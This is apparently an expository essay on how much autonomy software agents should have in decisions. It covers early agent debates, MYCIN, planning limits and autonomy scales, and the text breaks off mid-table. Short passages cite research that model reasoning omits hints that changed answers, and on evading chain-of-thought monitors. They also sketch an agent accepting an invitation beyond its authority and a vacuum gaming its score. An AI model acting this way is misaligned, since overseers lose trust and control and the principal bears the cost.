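# How much autonomy software agents should have when they help people decide

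## What an intelligent agent is, and when it becomes a partner in a decision

An intelligent agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out, usually repeatedly and toward some goal. The term covers household thermostats as well as the programs that now use large language models to write software, answer mail and book travel. Booking a flight includes choosing one, so a person who leaves the booking to a program has to decide how much of that choice to leave to it. Computer scientists took up that question in the 1990s, while they were still arguing over how to define an agent.

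### Three definitions and four test cases

The broadest definition in common use comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, whose chapter *Intelligent Agents* counts anything as an agent if we can regard it as using sensors to take in its surroundings and actuators to act on them. A percept is what the agent perceives at one moment, and the agent's behaviour is a function f : P* → A that assigns an action to every possible sequence of percepts. Software easily meets this definition, since keystrokes and file contents are percepts and displaying something on a screen is an action.

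Russell and Norvig call an agent rational if it picks the action with the highest expected score on some performance measure, given what it has perceived and the knowledge its designer built in. The designer usually supplies the measure too, and can get it wrong. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for the amount of dirt it picks up can score very well by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

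Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) require more of an agent in their survey *Intelligent Agents*. Under their weak notion of agency, an agent runs without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions (autonomy), communicates with other agents and possibly with people (social ability), responds in good time to changes around it (reactivity), and takes the initiative toward a goal (pro-activeness).

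Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, sought to distinguish agents from ordinary software, such as a payroll program, which also takes input and produces output. They define an agent as part of an environment that it senses and acts on over time. It pursues an agenda, which a designer may have given it, and its actions change what it will sense later. A payroll program is not an agent under this definition because its output does not normally change what it reads next and it does nothing between runs.

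The table applies the definitions, in that order, to a thermostat, a spam filter, a chatbot that only answers typed messages, and a coding agent. A coding agent is a language-model program that edits a software project's files and runs its tests.

| | Senses and acts | Autonomous, social, reactive and pro-active | Acts over time and changes its own later input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | yes | no | yes |
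| Spam filter | yes | no | doubtful |
| Chatbot | yes | doubtful | doubtful |
| Coding agent | yes | yes | yes |

Franklin and Graesser count the thermostat as an agent, though they concede that "Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes", and Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides that follows the textbook, lists thermostats beside humans and robots. But a thermostat fails the four-property test because it communicates with nobody and never takes the initiative. The spam filter fails for the same reasons. It also resembles the payroll program, because moving one message to the junk folder does not change which message arrives next. A filter that learns from the messages its owner moves out of the junk folder comes closer to passing. The chatbot's answer does affect the next question, but the program runs only when somebody types, and it is hard to say whether a good answer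 ever counts as initiative. The coding agent easily passes, because it edits a file, runs the tests, reads the failure and edits again, and it can ask its user questions along the way.

Every entry in the first column is yes. This fits Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent, which is broad enough to include a pocket calculator. They offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Wooldridge and Jennings also allow broad use of a stronger notion, popular in AI research, which describes agents in terms of belief, intention and obligation. They borrow Shoham's example of describing a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want current. The description is consistent but useless, since we already know how a switch works. For a system too complicated to predict from its mechanism, the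 same vocabulary may be the shortest way to say what the system will do.

In the table, the thermostat fits these definitions better than the chatbot does, even though many people take advice from chatbots and nobody meaningfully shares a decision with a thermostat. We therefore can't tell much about a system's part in what a person decides from how well it fits the definitions.

### Acting on someone's behalf

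Franklin and Graesser noticed that the definitions they had collected mixed two everyday uses of the word "agent": one who acts, and one who acts in place of another with permission. They defined the first use, because whoever acts in place of another also acts. Estate agents and travel agents are agents in the second sense, acting on behalf of a person or organisation called the principal.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of agent research, describes the principal as the party that gives an agent its objective and the legitimate authority to pursue it. The review distinguishes the principal from the operator, who may approve or monitor actions on the principal's behalf, and from people who are affected without having authorised anything. In a firm, these roles often belong to different parties. For example, an employee may approve an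 action that the firm pays for and that affects a customer.

From here on, "agent" means a program that takes in information about its surroundings, chooses actions toward a goal and carries them out. The relevant agents are those that act for a principal.

Wooldridge and Jennings open their survey with an imagined case in which a conference accepts a researcher's paper. Her digital assistant looks into travel without being asked and shows her the cheapest and most convenient options. A slightly updated version will serve as the running example. A researcher asks an agent to arrange her trip to a conference. The agent can read her mail and calendar, search for flights and use her payment card. It finds a refundable ticket at $700, which it can hold now and cancel later at no loss, and a non-refundable ticket on the same flight at $450 (the prices are invented). If she buys the cheaper ticket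 and then cannot travel, she loses the $450. The agent also does not know everything she knows. For instance, a relative may be ill, and she may not have mentioned it in her mail or calendar.

### Four stages, and who does them

A person can hand over some parts of a decision like this one and keep others. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divide the work that machines can take over into four stages, which are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be anything from fully manual to fully automatic. For the trip, the stages are finding the flights and the conference dates, comparing price against flexibility and travel time, settling on a ticket, and paying for it.

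A program is a tool when the person using it gathers the information, weighs the options, makes the choice and carries it out herself. It is an adviser when it gathers and weighs but leaves the choice to her. It is a delegate when it also makes the choice and carries it out. Here, a decision partner is an agent that takes on any part of the decision, so advisers and delegates both qualify.

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) discusses early programs in each of these roles. FilmFinder, a tool from Ben Shneiderman's laboratory at the University of Maryland, plotted some 1,500 films by year and popularity and let the user narrow them down with sliders. Letizia, an adviser from Pattie Maes's group at the MIT Media Laboratory, kept track of the web pages a person read and looked ahead along the links for others of interest. Kasbah, from the same group, was a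 marketplace where agents acted as delegates. Someone selling a second-hand CD could tell an agent to ask $12, accept no less than $9 and hold out for a high price until two months were nearly up. The agent then haggled without the seller's involvement.

These are roles in a particular decision, and one program can have several. The trip agent might advise on the flight and simply book the hotel. The line between tool and adviser can also be unclear. A fare website that lists every flight by price, because the researcher asked for that order, is a tool. A program that shows her the three "most convenient" flights has weighed some factors for her, and she will never see the flights it dropped. Zhu and Cai grade an agent's authority from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct action. That scale is sensible for what an agent may change in the world, but it puts a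 shortlist at the bottom, even though a shortlist can settle most of a decision.

### The 1997 debate

At two conferences in early 1997, Maes and Shneiderman disagreed about which of these roles software should have. Maes argued that computer users had too much to keep track of. A computer had once held only what its owner put there, but by 1997 it was connected to a network that changed every day, its typical user had no training, and the number of things to follow kept growing. People with too much to do delegate to students or assistants, and she saw no other solution for computer users. She granted that people who delegate lose some control and some skill. Someone who leaves the engine to a mechanic will never learn about engines, but in her view that is fine as long as there is always a mechanic to call.

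Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which the user acts on visible objects by pointing, in quick, reversible steps, and sees the result within a tenth of a second. People who can see and predict what their software does can take responsibility for what they decide with it. Responsibility was his main concern, and he thought that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" undermined it by making the computer seem responsible.

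Shneiderman also doubted that an agent would notice what a person notices. His group had plotted 4,700 juvenile justice cases by the offender's age and the number of days until a decision on treatment. The plot showed strange lines, which the researchers first took for a bug. The lines represented young people from one county, all brought in on the same day on the same drug charge, and he could not see how anyone would program an agent to anticipate that. This argument has held up less well than the one about responsibility, since software that learns from data now finds many patterns nobody specified.

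A small case of the responsibility problem arose when Alan Wexelblat took pictures with Shneiderman's camera during one of the debates. Almost all of them were unusable because the autofocus had fixed on a poster in the background. Shneiderman was willing to take part of the blame for giving poor instructions, and thought Wexelblat, as the user, and the manufacturer might each deserve a share.

By the end of the debate, Maes and Shneiderman held such similar positions that the moderator teased them about it. Maes said that agents complement a good interface, and that users must understand what an agent does and be able to bypass it. Shneiderman accepted that software could use adaptive algorithms internally, provided the behaviour users see stays predictable.

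I̶t is not clear how far this agreement reaches.

When an audience member asked about medical and cockpit systems, Maes replied that she had been working on applications where an error does little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page, because she thought it would be very hard to make agents that always do the right thing. Her defence of delegation therefore covers minor mistakes. Yet she explained the word "agent" by comparing it to a travel agent who buys a ticket on a customer's behalf, and the wrong ticket can be an expensive mistake. Neither speaker had data on whether people decide better with an agent than without one. Shneiderman closed by pleading for studies of real users doing real tasks.

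Norman (1997), in *How Might People Interact with Agents*, offers something like a compromise: people should be confident that an agent will take no expensive or unwanted action without explicit permission, and they should be able to trace and undo what it did. Under this rule, the trip agent may hold the refundable ticket but must ask before it buys the nonrefundable one. Somebody still has to tell the agent what counts as expensive or unwanted, and some researchers would find $450 expensive while others wouldn't. Norman also expected that people may want to hear about every action at first but will find full reports annoying once they trust the agent. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to build all this.

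### What a language-model agent consists of

Many earlier agents worked from rules and facts that programmers had written down. A language-model agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue the text it receives. On its own, the model only produces text. Functions called tools connect it to the world by, for example, searching for flights, reading a calendar or charging a card. The software that runs the model and its tools is the harness, which United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes as the scaffolding through which a model receives context, uses tools, maintains state and produces effects outside itself.

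For the trip, the harness sends the model the researcher's request and a description of the available tools. The model outputs text specifying a tool call, such as a flight search for certain dates. If its permissions allow the call, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost. This is the old loop of perceiving, choosing and acting, with text as the percept and a tool call as the action.

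Zhu and Cai argue for evaluating the whole configuration, S = (M, H, E, U), which consists of the model, the harness, the environment, and the user or institution that delegates. They cite work on coding agents in which changing the interface altered performance while the model stayed the same. *Trustworthy agents*, a post from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a similar argument about safety. It argues that even a well-trained model can be exploited through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool.

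An agent's permissions therefore don't always match its abilities, and a weak model can have broader credentials than a strong one. The trip agent is able to buy the non-refundable ticket because it has a payment tool and a model good enough to use it. A person has to choose the harness setting that determines whether a purchase goes through, triggers a question to the researcher, or fails.

Such settings apply to tool calls, so they control what the agent reads and what it carries out. The model weighs options and chooses between them internally, and the harness handles only the text the model produces. A setting that stops the agent from buying the non-refundable ticket will not stop it from leaving the refundable one off the list it shows her.

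## How knowledge-based agents reason and plan

A knowledge-based agent draws its conclusions from facts and rules that people wrote down, so a person who reads the rules can see how it weighed the options. People who built such agents also developed several features that users now want from language-model agents, such as a record of the agent's reasons and a list of things it must never do.

### Rules, facts and an inference engine

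A knowledge-based agent has a knowledge base of facts about the case at hand and general rules, usually of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". A separate program, the inference engine, applies the rules to the facts. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of a book on the medical program MYCIN, describes this separation as the overriding principle of MYCIN's design because it lets an expert add or correct a rule without reprogramming anything.

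Three invented rules for the conference trip show how an engine works:

1. If the researcher's department has not approved the trip, the trip may fall through.
2. If the trip may fall through and a ticket is non-refundable, buying that ticket puts money at risk.
3. If buying a ticket puts money at risk, the agent must ask before buying it.

Suppose the department has not yet approved the trip and the $450 ticket is non-refundable. In forward chaining, the engine starts from these facts and applies every rule whose conditions hold. From rule 1, it concludes that the trip may fall through. It adds that conclusion to the facts and can then apply rule 2, and then rule 3, so the agent must ask.

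In backward chaining, the engine starts from a question, in this case whether the agent must ask before buying the $450 ticket. Under rule 3, it must if the purchase puts money at risk. Under rule 2, the purchase does so if the trip might fall through, which under rule 1 depends on the department's approval. The engine can't derive the approval from any rule, so it looks it up or asks the researcher.

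Both methods give the same answer here. Backward chaining has the advantage of requesting only the information needed to answer the current question, while forward chaining uses whatever the researcher happens to mention.

But neither method can account for anything nobody wrote down. The rules don't mention sick relatives, so once the department approves the trip, they no longer give the agent any reason to ask.

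### MYCIN's rules and certainty factors

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating blood infections and meningitis. The original program had 200 rules, according to Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*, and it had almost 500 by 1978. Under one rule, if a bacterium of uncertain identity is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria.

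The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 for definitely false to +1 for definitely true. The evidence can be uncertain too. In Shortliffe's example, the certainty is 1.0 that the organism is gram-negative, 0.8 that it is a rod and 0.6 that it is aerobic. MYCIN took the lowest of these, 0.6, as the certainty of the conditions together. Lacher's *Stanford Certainty factor Algebra* multiplies that number by the rule's own factor, 0.8, to get the certainty of the conclusion, 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

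When a second rule supports the same conclusion, the formula in *Certainty Factor Combination* combines two positive factors x and y as x + y(1 − x). If the first rule contributes 0.48 and the second contributes 0.5, the total is 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. The order in which the engine applies the rules does not change the total.

Anyone can check this arithmetic by hand, but it is much harder to say what 0.74 means. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 1985) showed that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine them. The method still became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to *The Certainty Factor Model*. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later recommended belief networks, which look similar but follow probability theory.

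MYCIN chained backward from a single goal rule, which calls for treatment if some organism requires it. To check whether one did, it used a rule that organisms associated with significant disease require therapy, and then rules about what counts as significant. One of these rules treats an organism as probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule could determine where the organism came from, so MYCIN prompted the physician for the site. It also requested laboratory results directly, but it tried to deduce most other information before requesting it.

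A physician using MYCIN could type WHY or HOW to get an explanation. The explanation came from the same rules that produced the advice, so it reliably showed which rules the program had used, but it didn't explain why an expert had believed them. *Major Lessons from This Work* notes that MYCIN used one format for definitions (all *E. coli* are gram-negative rods), causes (streptomycin can cause deafness) and statistical patterns (outbreaks of one form of meningitis go with crowded living conditions). A physician with an unusual patient would want to know which kind of rule the program had used, since a definition will hold for that patient but a statistical pattern may not.

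### The 1979 evaluation

*Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN's prescriptions for meningitis with those of physicians. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. MYCIN and eight people (five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student) each prescribed treatment from the same written case summaries. The treatment the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

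Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program. They judged each prescription equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The edited version of the article, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, gives these results:

| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable or equivalent (of 80) | Cases acceptable to at least five of the eight raters (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable cause |
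|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest share of acceptable ratings, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. It tied with the county hospital's physicians on the number of cases in which a majority of the raters accepted the treatment, although those physicians often prescribed more drugs than necessary and MYCIN was more selective. The reported statistical test rejects the hypothesis that all ten prescribers were equally good. A gap between the lowest-rated prescribers and the rest could produce that result by itself, so I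 would not read it as evidence that MYCIN was better than the best specialists. MYCIN seems to have done about as well as they did on ten hard cases.

The raters disagreed with one another, which may help explain why even the best prescriber scored only 65%. In one case, four raters chose penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, and the other four rejected MYCIN's choice because they wanted a second drug as well.

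The experiment tested only part of a decision. People had already examined the patients and written the summaries, so MYCIN did not have to collect clinical observations. No physician made a decision with MYCIN's help, and Yu and colleagues said that its effect on patient care remained an open question.

### Why physicians never used it routinely

MYCIN's builders stopped active work on it in late 1978 and never tested it on hospital wards. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter from the same book, gives their reasons. Two of the medical experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the knowledge base was hard to find, and the computer scientists wanted to work on newer designs. The builders could have run a clinical test with little extra effort, but they expected physicians to reject the program however good its advice was.

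A physician would have had to find a terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. A consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Most physicians were also satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics.

MYCIN's builders chose backward chaining largely because a program that asks the questions can work with answers of one or two words, and so does not need to understand ordinary English. It also meant that a physician who knew something crucial had to wait until MYCIN asked about it. A visiting researcher, Alain Bonnet, wrote a program to let physicians describe the patient at the start, but it never worked well enough to include.

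The same team's next program, ONCOCIN, helped with chemotherapy and went into limited use at a Stanford clinic in 1981. It took physicians five to seven minutes to use and replaced a form they would otherwise have filled in by hand. They could enter information in any order and change the recommended treatment.

In a survey by the MYCIN team, physicians rated the ability to explain its reasoning as the most important requirement for an advice-giving program. MYCIN could do this, but its builders still did not expect physicians to use the program. Its knowledge base was also out of date within five years, because new antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections and nobody had updated the rules.

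### Planning with preconditions and effects

MYCIN produced recommendations. An agent that acts also needs a plan, which is a sequence of actions chosen in advance to reach a goal. In classical planning, the designer describes each possible action as an operator, with preconditions that must hold before the action and effects that hold after it. A program called a planner searches for a sequence of operators that leads from the initial state to the goal.

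Four operators are enough for a simple version of the trip:

| Operator | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Search for flights | conference dates known | flight options known |
| Hold the refundable ticket | flight options known | seat reserved |
| Buy the non-refundable ticket | flight options known; card available | seat reserved; $450 spent |
| Book the hotel | seat reserved | hotel booked |

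The agent starts with the dates and the card, and the goal is to have a seat and a hotel. Working backward, the planner finds that booking the hotel requires a seat. Two operators provide one, and both need the flight options from the search. The agent can therefore search for flights, either hold or buy a seat, and then book the hotel.

Both plans have three steps and reach the goal, so a basic planner may return either one. If the designer adds prices and asks for the cheapest plan, the planner will return the one with the $450 ticket. It does not consider the risk that she cannot travel, because none of its operators cancels the trip.

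That omission follows from the standard assumptions of classical planning, none of which holds for a conference trip. Weld and Etzioni (1994) list them in *The First Law of Robotics*: the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and every action has fully predictable effects.

A classical planner can only include actions from its list in a plan, which is a very useful property. The planner in the example will never email the organisers or move a meeting in the researcher's calendar, because nobody gave it an operator for either.

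### Acting while the world changes

An agent often learns how to reach a goal only after it has started. In an example from Georgeff and Lansky (1987), a traveller going from home to the airport picks up much of the necessary information on the way. Thinking longer beforehand does not always help. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argued that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the assumptions it is relying on.

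The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people form intentions, which, unlike desires, involve commitment. Someone who intends to fly on Tuesday stops comparing Tuesday with Wednesday and starts working out how to get to the airport. They can also rule out a Tuesday lunch across town without much further thought.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned this account into a design for software, the belief-desire-intention model. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, which may be wrong. Desires are outcomes it could pursue, and intentions are the ones it has committed to, together with the plans for reaching them. The agent repeats a loop:

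1. It looks at recent events and finds the plans that could respond to them.
2. It chooses among those plans.
3. It adds the chosen plans to its intentions.
4. It carries out the next step of an intention.
5. It takes in any new events.
6. It drops intentions that it has achieved or that have become impossible.

For the trip, the request to travel is the first event. The agent finds a plan for booking conference travel, commits to it and searches for flights. If the airline cancels the chosen flight, the agent can no longer fulfil its intention to take that flight, so it drops the intention. The cancellation is also an event, and it may match another plan, such as looking for the next departure.

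A programmer usually writes the agent's plans in advance and stores them in a library. A person can read the library to see what the agent might do, but if it has no plan for an event such as a cancelled flight, the agent may have nothing to try.

The loop does not specify how often the agent should reconsider an intention that still looks possible. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied this in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by reaching them in time. They varied how fast the grid changed relative to the agent's speed, and how many steps of a plan the agent carried out before reconsidering. A bold agent finished its current plan first, while a cautious agent reconsidered at every opportunity.

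Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the grid changed quickly, cautious agents could do better, since they abandoned holes that had vanished and detected new ones nearby. Frequent planning reduced an agent's performance more when each plan took longer to make.

So no single level of commitment is best everywhere, and a trip agent should probably check prices more often in the week of a sale than in a quiet month. The result applies less to the $450 ticket, because a Tileworld agent that commits to the wrong hole loses time but can go on to the next one, while the researcher cannot get her money back by reconsidering after the purchase.

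### Writing limits into the planner

Weld and Etzioni wanted agents to avoid harm while following orders. In one of their examples, a person tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup. The fault lies in the goal, which didn't include protecting those files. Weld and Etzioni propose giving the planner two kinds of conditions that apply whatever the goal.

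If a *dont-disturb* condition is true at the start, no step of the plan may make it false. For each file, the condition is that the file is either on backup tape or still on the disk. A *restore* condition only has to be true again at the end. For example, an agent may decompress old mail to search it, provided it compresses the mail again afterwards.

*Dont-disturb* takes priority over the person's orders, so the agent must refuse an order that it can carry out only by deleting files without a backup. *Restore* ranks below the orders, so the agent leaves its changes in place if it has no other way to do the job.

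Each time the planner considers adding an action, it compares the action's effects with the *dont-disturb* conditions. If an effect might break one, the planner has four possible responses:

- *Disavow.* The effect was already true at the start, so the action changes nothing and the planner may add it.
- *Confront.* The effect occurs only under some circumstance, and the planner makes sure that the circumstance does not arise.
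- *Evade.* The planner adds a step that keeps the condition true in another way, such as copying the file to tape before deleting it.
- *Refuse.* The planner rejects the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

The researcher could set the same kind of condition for her money, requiring that every dollar now in her account either stay there or remain refundable. Buying the $450 ticket would break that condition. The planner could satisfy it by adding a cancellation option that makes the fare refundable, if the airline sells one, or by holding the $700 ticket instead.

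The *dont-disturb* conditions apply only to changes the agent itself makes, relative to the initial state. If a private file is already readable by everyone, the agent does not have to fix this. Because of this limit, an agent can always satisfy every *dont-disturb* condition at once by leaving things as they are, so a person who writes many of them cannot accidentally make them contradict one another.

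The conditions are absolute, however. Her rule about money blocks a non-refundable $1 booking fee as well as a $450 ticket. Weld and Etzioni recognized that using some of a resource can be reasonable. They considered telling the agent to use as little as possible, but the planner might then have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least. They left open how to handle trade-offs without so much computation, and how to plan without assuming a static world and complete information. A person must also think of each condition in advance and have the authority to impose it.

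Fox and Das (2000) focused more on trade-offs in *Safe and Sound*, a book about AI in medicine and other hazardous work. Their agent starts from a clinical problem, lists the possible treatments and uses its knowledge base to build arguments for and against each one. For example, an argument for a painkiller might be that it relieves this kind of pain, and an argument against it might be that the patient once had a stomach ulcer. The agent then compares the options, commits to one and carries out the corresponding plan. Each argument stays linked to the facts and rules behind it, so a physician can reject one argument without discarding the rest. Fox and Das also expressed safety rules in terms of what is obligatory and what is permitted.

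The argument for the researcher buying the $450 ticket is that it saves $250, and the argument against is that she loses the whole fare if the trip is cancelled. Seeing both would help her, and she could add that her father is ill. But an agent choosing without her must decide how much each argument counts. Counting the arguments equally treats a small saving like a serious danger, and weighting them raises the same problem as certainty factors, where the numbers are hard to justify even though the sums are easy to follow.

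### What changes with a language model

A language-model agent usually writes its own plan. It doesn't need a rule about ill relatives to work out that "my father may need an operation that week" affects which ticket to buy. The researcher can mention this at any point and in any words, which MYCIN's builders never managed to allow. The agent can handle far more kinds of trip because nobody has to foresee each one and write operators for it.

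Language models have also become much better at the planning that classical planners do. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested three models on formal planning tasks like those used in planning competitions. The strongest, GPT-5, solved about as many standard tasks as LAMA, an established classical planner. All three models did worse when the researchers replaced meaningful names in the tasks with meaningless ones. A classical planner depends on the logical form of the operators, so renaming "hold ticket" as "xq7" should not affect what it can solve. Newer models may have narrowed this gap, but a good record on such tasks doesn't guarantee that any particular plan will work.

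In those tasks, someone had written down every operator, so a simple program could check each plan. Most language-model agents work without such a description. A coding agent that can run any command on a computer has a practically unlimited set of actions, and nobody has listed the effects of each. Weld and Etzioni's check needs that list because it compares every effect of an action with every condition. A harness that offers only a few tools restores some certainty. For example, an agent with no payment tool can't pay through one. The harness offers less protection if it includes a broad tool such as email, since a message can cancel a hotel room or accept an invitation.

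It is also harder to find out why the agent chose as it did. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is often easier to read than a chain of MYCIN's rules, but it may leave out what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. On average, the written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. In the remaining cases, the reasoning would have looked complete to a reader even though it omitted the hint that changed the answer.

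A model can use a hint like that without writing anything down, so the experiment may understate how much written reasoning reveals on harder tasks. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) studied tasks so difficult that models had to reason in writing to complete them, and found that the models then had much more trouble hiding what they were doing from a monitor reading the text. Choosing between two tickets is easy by comparison, so if an airline's advertisement swayed the agent toward the $450 fare, the agent might well give only the price as its reason.

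A designer can combine the two approaches by having a language model translate the researcher's request into operators and conditions, which a classical planner then uses to find a plan. The plan will satisfy every condition the planner receives, and the researcher can read those conditions before anything happens, although people may not notice mistakes in a plan they are shown. The translation is the weak point, because if the model leaves out her father's illness, the planner will return a plan that is correct in every step but doesn't reflect the illness.

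## What autonomy means and how it is graded

People may call an agent autonomous because it is good at a job, because it has permission to do the job, or because it does the job without involving anyone. An agent's capability is what it can do, whether or not anyone allows it. Its authority is what somebody has permitted it to decide or do. Its autonomy is how far it decides and acts without a person's involvement.

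Current definitions of "agent" often mix capability, autonomy and authority. *Defining AI Agents*, a September 2026 survey by Lassiter and Bent, quotes OpenAI's description of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". "Accomplish" concerns capability, "independently" concerns autonomy, and "on your behalf" suggests authority. The survey also quotes Anthropic's definition, which describes language models that direct their own processes and use of tools and doesn't mention a principal. The confusion affects users too. In work by Shome and colleagues (2026), cited in the survey, people hesitated to give an agent instructions because they didn't know how far it would go.

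### When capability, authority and autonomy come apart

NASA's early Mars rovers could do more than NASA allowed them to do. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) explains that a large team of engineers directed the rovers closely because a failure would have been very expensive and NASA did not fully trust them to act alone.

An agent can also be allowed to do something it can't do well. Suppose the researcher lets her trip agent buy any ticket under $500 without asking. The organisers list the conference's start date as "3/4", meaning 3 April. The agent reads this as 4 March and buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong month.

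Finally, an agent can act alone without permission. The researcher lets the agent use her email to ask the organisers about dates. It finds an invitation to a dinner for speakers and accepts it in her name. The agent was able to accept and did so without her, but she had only authorised it to ask about dates. The harness did not stop it because the same email tool sends both kinds of message.

Bradshaw and colleagues describe such problems in terms of self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. In everyday speech, "autonomous" can mean either, as when it describes a person who can live independently or a region that governs itself. A machine that is low on both is a burden to its operators. Giving a self-sufficient machine little freedom, as with the rovers, leads to under-reliance. Giving a machine more freedom than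 it can handle, as with the misread date, leads to over-trust. A machine that is high on both can still cause trouble when the people working with it can't tell what it is doing or why.

Close control may have been the better choice for NASA's Mars rovers, even if they would usually have operated safely without it, because nobody can repair a rover on Mars. The term "under-reliance" implies that NASA was too cautious, so it may not fit this case.

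The dinner invitation is harder to describe in these terms because the agent acted more freely than the researcher had allowed. Self-directedness covers both the freedom people give a machine and the freedom with which it acts, so it helps to call the first authority and the second autonomy.

### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known scale of automation comes from a review of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, distinguished ten ways to divide a job between a person and a computer:

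1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it.
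7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person what it did only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person what it did.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, does it if so, and decides whether to tell the person.

The difference between levels 5 and 6 is easy to overlook. If the researcher is asleep when a message about the $450 ticket arrives, a level 5 agent will not buy the ticket, but a level 6 agent will buy it once the time for objections has passed.

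The scale measures several things at once. Levels 2 to 4 mostly concern who finds and selects the options, and levels 5 and 6 concern the person's consent. From level 7 to level 9, the computer does the same work, and only the person's knowledge of it changes. A two-level increase could therefore mean that an agent does more or only that it reports less.

### A level for each stage

Parasuraman and colleagues revised the list in 2000. At their level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 3 it narrows the options to a few. More importantly, they argued that designers should choose a level separately for each of the four stages of a task. An air traffic system, for example, could collect and analyse radar data automatically while a controller makes every decision.

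A designer who follows this model chooses the levels mainly by how they affect the people involved, such as whether those people still understand the situation and keep their skills. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious a bad outcome would be. The effects on people come first because automation changes their work as well as replacing some of it.

Grading each stage separately makes the influence of a shortlist easier to see. Suppose the trip agent finds 60 flights and shows the researcher three, and she chooses one and pays for it herself. Zhu and Cai's scale puts this agent near the bottom, and so does Sheridan and Verplank's, at level 2. Graded by stage, the agent is almost fully automatic in gathering and analysing information, and fully manual in choosing and in carrying out the choice. She can then see that the analysis is the stage to check, because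 that is where the agent dropped 57 flights.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent's autonomy by its user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They illustrate the levels with one imagined agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. Its user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

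| Level and user's role | What the agent does | How the user controls it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code as the user works | Plans and directs everything, and approves any action the agent proposes |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the work alongside the user | Edits the plan and the results, divides up the tasks, and can take over at any time |
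| 3. Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks for advice and preferences along the way | Comments, requests changes and can pause the agent, but may be unable to take over |
| 4. Approver | Makes most decisions alone and contacts the user only when it is blocked | Specifies in advance which actions need approval, supplies passwords, and approves or rejects |
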